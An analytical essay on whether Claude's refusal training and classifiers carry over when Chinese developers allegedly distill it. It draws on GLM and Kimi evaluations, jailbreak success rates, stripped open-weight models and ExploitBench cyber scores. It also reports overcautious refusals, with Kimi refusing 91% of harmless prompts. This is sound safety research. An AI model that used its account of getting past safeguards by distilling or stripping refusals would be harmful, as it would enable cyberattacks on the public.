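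The last two columns differ only in formatting. Chat models normally receive prompts with special markers at the start and end of the user's message, and the plain format omits them. On Gemma this made a difference of 32 percentage points. Surprisingly, when Budathoki and colleagues gave the markers to only the teacher or only the student, Llama and Gemma kept almost all of their safety behaviour. A distiller might preserve or ruin a model's refusals through a formatting decision that seemed unrelated to safety.

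A student model might pick up caution from harmless answers through subliminal learning, an effect discovered in 2025. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes how a student can acquire a teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits. But Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, who discovered the effect, did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models. Moonshot and Zhipu start from their own base models, so training on Claude's programming answers probably won't give their models its caution through subliminal learning.

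All of these student models were small, and the two experiments that found a loss of refusals tested them right after distillation. A large developer can add refusal training after distillation, which may repair any damage. Checking whether developers do this would require examining their finished models.

### What evaluators found in GLM

The most closely tested model of this kind is GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", and that Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment. How much of GLM-5.2 came from either model is unknown.

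The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which often made the answers less detailed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that copies have learned next to nothing about safety, regardless of where GLM-5.2 learned to refuse.

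The results were very different when the prompts didn't mention a crime. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten of the ExploitBench exercises in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it refused none of them in runs of up to 300 turns. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the test.

CAISI's figures suggest that Claude's refusal training does not stop exploit development on its own, so GLM-5.2's results on these safeguard tests may not come from a failure to inherit it. CAISI ran the tests on the US models as the public gets them, with classifiers where the developer uses them, and on GLM-5.2 with nothing added. In a separate test of ability, it switched off the US models' system-level safeguards but left their refusal training in place. Mythos Preview then captured 57.2% of the available points on ExploitBench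 and Opus 4.8 captured 38.1%, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The two US models could not have scored this high if they had refused to write exploits.

Refusal training doesn't appear to keep the US models from doing this work either. Classifiers block it, as with Fable 5. GLM-5.2 behaves on these tasks about as one would expect of any strong model without a classifier, copied or not. Even a perfect copy of Claude's weights would have the same gap, because the weights don't include the classifiers.

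The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the French nonprofit SaferAI set it in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's tasks probably did not state a harmful purpose, which would explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of them even though CAISI found that it refuses most malicious requests. If SaferAI used the ordinary public version of Opus, its classifiers may also account for much of the difference between the two models.

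Zhipu seems to have acted on some of the criticism in its next version, GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the attacks, so the exact range deserves some caution. The tests also compared Claude under full protection with GLM-5.3 under whatever safeguards it retains as an open-weight model, so they can't show how the two companies' refusal training compares.

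### Other models accused of copying

If copying reliably stripped out refusals, the models of accused distillers should do badly in comparisons with other models. Some do surprisingly well.

The broadest comparison is a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet. Its director, Adam Hadley, published the results in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. The organisation tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and 4 closed, with harmful requests and graded nearly 2,500 responses. It gave each model each request once, with no jailbreak or follow-up.

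The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content anyway, and these responses could easily be miscounted as cautious. The figures include two models whose safety training had been removed by third parties. If every model gave the same number of responses, excluding those two would raise the full refusal rate to about 61%.

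Hadley concludes that the division between open and closed models is "not the fault line". Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and MiniMax, a Chinese company that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, came close behind. The ranking doesn't prove that the MiniMax model's caution came from Claude, since MiniMax's own staff could have trained it to be cautious. But if MiniMax did distill Claude, doing so evidently didn't prevent the company from releasing a model that refuses harmful requests.

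In the pilot, Hadley's team presented the same technical request with different stated purposes. The models complied 17% of the time when the user declared an intention to cause harm, and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. GLM-5.2's pattern of refusing openly malicious requests and helping with the rest is poor evidence of copying, because it is an extreme case of a weakness found across the whole field, including in closed models.

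*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared 12 models working as agents, which carry out tasks, across 16 kinds of risk. The Claude models were again the safest, and attacks on them succeeded less than 40% of the time. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, ranked next, ahead of several closed models. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 was the worst, but the closed models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Doubao Seed 1.6 were also in the high-risk group.

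A model from a company accused of distillation can even be too cautious. In *RefusalBench*, a test of how models handle questions about biological research, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was one of nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but it also refused 91% of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20, from a US company, refused 3% of the harmless prompts. Kimi K2.6 was also in CAISI's safeguard and security tests, where the Chinese models other than GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions even more freely. The two results are hard to reconcile unless refusals depend heavily on how the question is worded or how the model is run, so a single refusal rate is weak evidence of how cautious a model is.

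None of these tests shows that distillation causes weak refusals, because none compares the same model trained with and without the teacher's answers. Another obvious explanation is that some developers put little effort into safety. The Next Web reports that Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and cites the Stanford researcher Graham Webster's observation that China's rules concentrate more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of biology or cyber tools. Developers under those rules already have to train their models to avoid certain subjects, so if their models help with exploits, the developers probably had other priorities, and would have had them even without Claude's answers.

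### Closed copies and open-weight copies

If a copy stays closed, its owner decides how safe it is. The owner can add every kind of guardrail the original had and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. The owner can also add no guardrails, or keep an unguarded version for its own staff or its government.

Publishing the weights removes most of this control. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days, it could have blocked a dangerous request or withdrawn the model. Afterwards, it could do so only for customers who used its service. The only safeguard included in the downloaded weights is the refusal training, which people can undo.

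In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, the two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Both were publicly available builds of open-weight models, so anyone wanting to misuse them would not have had to strip them first. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only by prompting, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. The same limit applies to the good scores of MiniMax and GLM-5.1, where their weights are public.

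Hadley notes that stripping a model's guardrails can make it perform worse, and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models, though researchers have demonstrated stripping on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. As of July 2026, he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of how well its guardrails withstood removal. Refusals that survived an attempt to remove them would benefit the public far more than a high score on a benchmark of polite requests, and Hadley calls building them one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety.

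An open-weight model trained without distillation can lose its refusals in the same way. For someone determined to do harm, it therefore makes little difference whether an open-weight copy learned to refuse from its teacher, from its developer or not at all. It matters more for people who use the model unmodified, including customers of the many companies that host open-weight models. If the distiller trained the copy to refuse, a customer who openly asks for help with an attack may still get a refusal.

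## Whether guardrails keep dangerous abilities out of the copy

The harm an unguarded copy can do is limited by its abilities. If guardrails on the original keep its most dangerous skills out of the copy, they still protect people after the copying is done, because stripping a model's refusals can't bring out a skill it never had.

Kimi K3 looks like a case where guardrails kept a dangerous ability out of a copy. In July 2026 it came close to Claude Fable 5 on several programming tests but scored far below the leading US models at writing exploits, which Fable 5's classifiers block. The gap could have other causes, though, and results from newer Chinese models suggest that blocked answers explain only part of it.

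### What a blocked answer takes out of the training data

A distiller can train a student only on the answers that arrive. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if the teacher's guardrails let through the answer to a prompt $x$ and 0 if they block it, and let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the student's loss on that answer. The distiller then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[a(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\right]$$

A blocked prompt adds nothing to this average, so training never pushes the student towards the teacher's answer.

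Guardrails can also cut an answer off partway. Writing an exploit takes a model many turns, each a round of reasoning followed by one action, such as running a program. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers flagged attempts at the ExploitBench exercises after 27 turns on average. Lee and Brumley (2026), who introduced the exercises in *ExploitBench*, found that when Mythos Preview succeeded, it finished the exploit between turns 110 and 200. A distiller who kept everything up to the block would have only the start of the work.

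Some dangerous answers get through. The classifiers missed 3 of 410 attempts. At that rate, a distiller who made 100,000 attempts would get about 700 unflagged transcripts, unless the developer banned the accounts first.

Harmless answers probably pass on more of the dangerous ability. When a prompt is given zero weight, the student's behaviour on it still depends on its earlier training and on whatever it learns from related prompts. Hinton's small network recognised most 3s without having seen one in training, although it had the teacher's full probabilities to learn from. A student trained on thousands of ordinary debugging sessions learns skills that an exploit writer needs, such as how programs handle memory, how to read a crash report and how to keep a long investigation on track. A developer can't block debugging without giving up much of what customers pay for.

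### The assessment of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together and published the results four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, one of writing exploits and one of attacking a network.

The exploit test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 achievements, which a program checks automatically. They form five stages:

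1. Run the faulty code (2 achievements).
2. Make it misbehave or crash (3).
3. Turn the fault into controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain such faults (4).
4. Read and write memory outside the sandbox (5).
5. Take control of the program (2).

The last achievement is arbitrary code execution, meaning the target runs whatever code the attacker chooses. The overall score is the share of available achievements a model reaches across all the vulnerabilities. A model that always completed the first two stages but got no further would score about 31%.

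The network test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and tries to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally taking data out. Its score is the average number of steps it completes over ten runs, each limited to 100 million tokens.

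| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The network scores probably understate the difference, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. But the simulated company had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one complete run that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access.

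K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task, so its low scores reflect a lack of ability rather than refusals. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability as well.

### The Decoder's hypothesis

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as one explanation for the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, K3 would have picked up those skills. But Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the collected answers would contain few exploits for K3 to learn from.

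K3's other results fit this account quite well. Zhipu's model card for its later *GLM-5.3* compares several models on the same tests, including these four. The last column gives results for the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share.

| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 / Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Working from a command line | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
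| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| CyberGym | Triggering known vulnerabilities | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

Zhipu labels the last column as Fable 5 with its fallback to a weaker model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the 78.0 score to Mythos 5 instead. That makes more sense, because Fable 5's classifiers stop nearly all attempts at ExploitBench.

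DeepSWE is the most useful comparison for the hypothesis because it separates strong models from weak ones. K3 scored within about two points of Fable 5 on DeepSWE but trailed it by 46 points on ExploitBench. Terminal Bench and CyberGym are less useful because all the models in the table scored within about eight points of one another.

The Decoder also sees support in the institutes' decision to switch off the US models' safeguards, which revealed skills that distillers could hardly have reached through a public interface. But this shows only that the skills were out of reach, which would be true whether or not Moonshot copied anything. K3's weakness at exploits is therefore poor evidence for the allegation that Moonshot trained it on Fable 5.

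### Which Claude model Moonshot could have learned from

The 44-point gap is between K3 and the best US models, which the institutes did not name (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But K3's teacher was probably weaker than those models, because the published evidence that Moonshot copied Opus is much stronger than the evidence that it copied Fable 5.

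Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it with its system-level safeguards off. GLM-5.2 scored three points lower in those tests than in the joint assessment, but even allowing for that difference, K3 was probably within ten points of Opus 4.8. If Opus was the teacher, imitating a complete set of its unfiltered answers might not have made K3 much better at exploits, because Opus wasn't very good at them either.

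K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution looks ordinary compared with the results of publicly available models. Lee and Brumley tested eight of these in May 2026, including Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only GPT-5.5 succeeded, on one vulnerability, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use, succeeded on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

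If guardrails kept advanced exploits out of K3, vetted access to Mythos Preview may have done more than the classifiers on Opus. Moonshot couldn't collect answers from Mythos Preview without getting into a closed programme. When Anthropic later sold a model of that strength to the public, Fable 5, it used classifiers to restrict access to the same kind of skill.

### Whether K3 is weaker in general

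Another possibility is that K3 is weaker than its programming scores suggest, and that exploit writing is hard enough to reveal the weakness. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argues that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes don't generalise as well as proprietary ones. Clark has a commercial interest in that view, but testers with less at stake have found something similar.

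The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own servers for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on short technical tasks, including some on browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. It solved none of the hardest problems, which require researching vulnerabilities in real software. Irregular attributed the remaining gap more to K3's unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of basic security knowledge.

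If The Decoder's hypothesis were right, a student model deprived of answers about hacking should lack knowledge of hacking, but K3 seems to have plenty. A narrower version of the hypothesis could still be true. Since Fable 5's classifiers cut exploit attempts short, a distiller might collect the knowledge without ever seeing how the model finishes a long attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI's July study of other open-weight models, acknowledges that when a model gets stuck in a simulated network, its progress alone doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan.

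General weakness explains GLM-5.2's results better than it explains K3's. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench, a private set of non-security exercises in translating programs between programming languages. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about half of Mythos Preview's 80.1%, whereas on ExploitBench it reached somewhat over a third of Mythos Preview's score. But CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched a more recent US model than its overall ability did. If blocked answers were its main handicap, its hacking should have been further behind than its other abilities.

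Other measurements suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag in cyber skills than in general ability, although it measured the two lags several months apart and on different models. If Zhipu's figures are right, K3's score on DeepSWE also makes it unlikely that the model is weak at all difficult tasks.

Moonshot's models were also weak at hacking before Fable 5 existed. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber skills and mathematical reasoning. Guardrails don't block mathematics, so at least the weakness in mathematics had another cause.

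### How far the tests can be trusted

The assessment of K3 was preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

K3 could have a small ability to achieve arbitrary code execution that the test missed. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each vulnerability would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. But a model that succeeded about half the time, as the US models did, would almost never fail on all 41, so chance doesn't explain the gap between them and K3.

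The way a test is run could explain more of the gap. When Lee and Brumley gave models reminders partway through, such as to submit their work for checking, GPT-5.5 reached the third stage on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. UK AISI thought its July tests of open-weight models slightly underestimated them because it had not tried to get the best performance from each one. Someone who spent weeks adapting K3 to exploit development might therefore get a higher score than the institutes did. But closing a 44-point gap would take a very large improvement, and K3 also trailed in the network test and on Irregular's hardest problems.

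### What developers choose to train

A developer can train a model to write exploits without using a teacher model's answers. Reinforcement learning suits this skill because a program can check whether an exploit works, as ExploitBench does. K3's low score may only mean that Moonshot did little of this training.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how much practice can matter. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from further training. In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities.

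According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu was not aiming to train the model to build exploits, and its skill at doing so rose further than the company intended. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that Zhipu calls the cyber abilities "emergent" and attributes them to longer and more varied training in software development. The accounts differ on how much security material the training included, but in both, training on something less dangerous made the model much better at exploits.

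Claude's answers may also have contributed, since Anthropic accuses Zhipu of collecting them that summer. But 54.4% is well above what Opus 4.8 scored with its safeguards off, and Fable 5's classifiers were blocking this work. Imitating the answers Zhipu could easily get therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the rise.

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, found that GLM-5.1 did better overall at hacking than Opus 4.6, the model from which Zhipu allegedly distilled it. The test had ten scenarios built on vulnerabilities that Lebovic's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and if Opus refused any of the work, the comparison would overstate GLM-5.1's relative ability. Lebovic also found that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1. Still, the result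 is evidence against assuming that a model can't surpass the one whose answers it was trained on.

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from both the training texts and the reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping the model's general programming skill. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

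Kimi K3.1 Pro was still very good at hacking. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off.

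If Moonshot removed what it said it did, K3.1 Pro learned to attack networks mostly from material on other subjects. Outsiders can't check the training data, and the removal may have been incomplete. The simulated networks also test different skills from ExploitBench, so K3.1 Pro could still be poor at browser exploits. But the result makes it hard to believe that a filter on Claude's answers could have kept hacking ability out of Moonshot's models for long, when Moonshot's own filter on all its training data apparently didn't.

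### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a student of a guarded teacher with one of the same teacher without safeguards, testing both on ordinary software tasks and on exploits. The students should start out identical and train on the same number of answers, and the two kinds of task should be about equally long and difficult.

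If blocked answers hold a copy back, the student of the unguarded teacher should do better on exploits than the student of the guarded one, but no better on ordinary tasks. If the two students do equally badly on exploits, the guardrails made no difference, and the cause is more likely to be the students' general ability or a lack of practice. Researchers could distinguish between these two causes by giving both students the same reinforcement learning on security exercises, without further answers from either teacher. A large rise in exploit scores would suggest that the students had lacked practice. Researchers could also repeat the tests with different tools and reminders to measure how much of the gap came from the testing.

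Only a company with a leading model, or someone it trusts with a version without guardrails, could run this experiment on hacking. But researchers have already made the central comparison in another dangerous field.

### How much permitted answers teach

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, trained an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers and tested it on eight harmful tasks in chemistry. They measured the share of the gap closed:

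$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is the score on the harmful tasks, $W$ is the weaker model before training, $F$ is the same model after training, and $S$ is the stronger model without restrictions. If the weaker model scores 2 before training and 4 after, and the stronger model scores 6, training has closed half of the gap.

Training on answers that guardrails permit closed 33.7% of the gap, compared with 50.9% for training on answers that guardrails forbid. The guardrails therefore cut the student's gain by about a third, but the student still got the other two thirds from answers that no guardrail had a reason to block. Several members of the team work at Anthropic, which gains little from showing weaknesses in its safeguards, so the finding is more credible than it would be from a rival.

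Training on a newer teacher's permitted answers closed 71.1% of the gap to the older unrestricted model. A student of the guarded newer model thus did better than a student of the older model without guardrails. The newer model's guardrails may still have limited what the student learned, since the forbidden answers might have taught it even more. The share would also be smaller if measured against the newer model's own unrestricted ability.

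For public safety, though, how capable a copy is often matters more than how far it trails the newest model. If a dangerous task requires a certain level of skill, each improvement in the teacher model brings the student closer to that level, even when every teacher has guardrails. Blocking dangerous answers may then only delay when a student reaches it.

The exact shares come from one field and don't necessarily apply to hacking, where guardrails may well keep less ability out of the copy. Zhipu's experience suggests that a developer can let a model practise exploits on a computer and check the results automatically. Checking a chemical procedure takes a laboratory or an expert, so a distiller who can't get the teacher's answers has a harder time replacing them.

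## How long the public is protected before an unguarded copy appears

Without guardrails, anyone could have misused Claude Fable 5 from 9 June 2026, the day it went on sale. With them, a member of the public who wanted its full hacking ability had to get past the classifiers or wait for an equally capable model without guardrails. The protection lasts for the shorter of the two periods:

$$P = \min(J, L)$$

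$J$ is the time a misuser needs to find a jailbreak, and $L$ is the lag before an open-weight model catches up. If a misuser never finds a jailbreak, how long the public is protected from them depends only on $L$.

Fable 5's lag was somewhere between eleven weeks and five months. Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, eleven weeks after Fable 5's launch, but GLM-5.3 was still clearly worse at writing exploits. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 148 days after the launch. In simulated network attacks, it did about as well as Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5.

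By the time an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, closed developers have usually released a stronger one, so misusers who rely on open-weight models stay some months behind. But their tools keep improving. UK AISI wrote in December that the gap in cyber skills had "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models had become more capable.

### Why open-weight models arrive later

One cause of the lag is computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where the leading open-weight developers are based. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China also lacks the vast amounts of data a leading model needs.

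Secrecy also helps a leading developer stay ahead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which one developer pulls ahead with a research advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They expect no advance to stay secret forever, especially with distillation.

Open-weight developers can also lengthen the lag by releasing their weights later. Axios reported that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, while giving selected security partners access.

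Distillation shortens the lag, but no study has measured by how much. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counts how many days open-weight models trail the best closed model on sale. By this count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, while Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, was 175 days behind. The US agencies accuse Moonshot of distillation and name only Chinese companies. However, the 111-day difference doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Moonshot and Amazon also have different engineers, methods and priorities. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024, before the campaigns the agencies describe, though Meta had plenty of chips.

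Distillation removes only part of the protection. If open-weight developers would need nine months to catch up on their own but only five with distillation, guardrails would protect the public for five months instead of nine. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka's method is the simplest. Let $O(t)$ be the score of the best open-weight model available on day $t$, and $C(s)$ the score of the best closed model on sale on day $s$. The lag is

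$$L(t) = t - \min\{\,s : C(s) \ge O(t)\,\}$$

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on an index of general ability run by the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that open-weight models lagged behind closed models in general ability by an average of four months. It measures general ability with a single score that combines many benchmarks. Because that score is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated it many times on random resamples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch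 AI required them to have the higher score outright.

To measure the lag in cyber skills, UK AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task for each model. Some tasks were suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge, and some for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On a simulated company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations. Combining both results, it puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September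 2025.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, gives Epoch AI's own figure for the lag in cyber skills. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on their cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that Mythos Preview scored 165 and the leading models in October scored 171, but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

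| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, through most of 2025 | Cyber | several | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

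### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because researchers stop counting on different days. Between releases of open-weight models, the lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind Fable 5.1 was 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days a month later, although neither model had changed. UK AISI stops counting when the open-weight model is released, whereas Epoch AI's cyber figure runs to mid-October, about seven weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights. If Epoch AI had stopped at that release, its figure would be about five months, well within UK AISI's range.

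The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and counted the months between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. Open-weight developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. If so, the lag on real tasks could be longer than most of the figures in the table.

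The private figures could also be too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Raschka and the LessWrong team agree closely when they examine the same pair of models. Both give a lag of a little over four months for DeepSeek's R1, which came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview.

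Raschka counts only closed models on sale to the public and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The public release is the right starting point for judging guardrails, because the public can't misuse a model it can't access.

### Whether hacking ability takes longer to spread

Epoch AI's estimates of the lag, six to seven months for cyber skills and four months for general ability, are not comparable, so they are weak evidence that hacking ability spreads more slowly or that guardrails keep hacking answers from distillers. The general figure is an average over five months under the generous rule, while the cyber figure describes a single day in October and appears to compare the scores directly. Under the stricter rule, the general lag is six months, close to the cyber figure.

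CAISI avoided most of these problems by measuring overall ability and cyber skills in one model at the same time. It found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall, where it was similar to GPT-5.2, and by four months in cyber skills, where it was similar to Opus 4.6. So hacking ability took less time to spread in that comparison.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the opposite pattern, with a longer lag in cyber skills than in general ability. It was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, but the closed model that UK AISI found comparable in cyber skills was 148 days older. The two figures come from different tests, and Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's hacking, whereas Zhipu had let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks. How far an open-weight model trails in hacking seems to depend heavily on what its developer wants, so the cyber lag may not always be longer.

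### Whether past lags predict future ones

All of these measurements cover gaps that open-weight models have already closed, so they leave out any gap that is still open and may turn out to be longer. UK AISI cautioned in July that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level in UK AISI's tests, and its weights came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

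Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities has shrunk since 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and found that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four, and the LessWrong team found that the gap had been widening since R1 came out in January 2025.

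These findings can all be true, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first closed model of an era, while the others measure the gap to the best models at any given time. Cloutier and colleagues' approach suits the question of guardrails quite well, since defenders are least prepared for the first model with a dangerous new skill. But the time to match has halved only twice over the three eras, which is too few to predict a third halving.

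### What defenders did with the time

UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who can use the strongest closed models. Anthropic planned for this when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to vetted organisations. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. The number comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present the programme as a success, and the vulnerabilities still had to be fixed after they were found.

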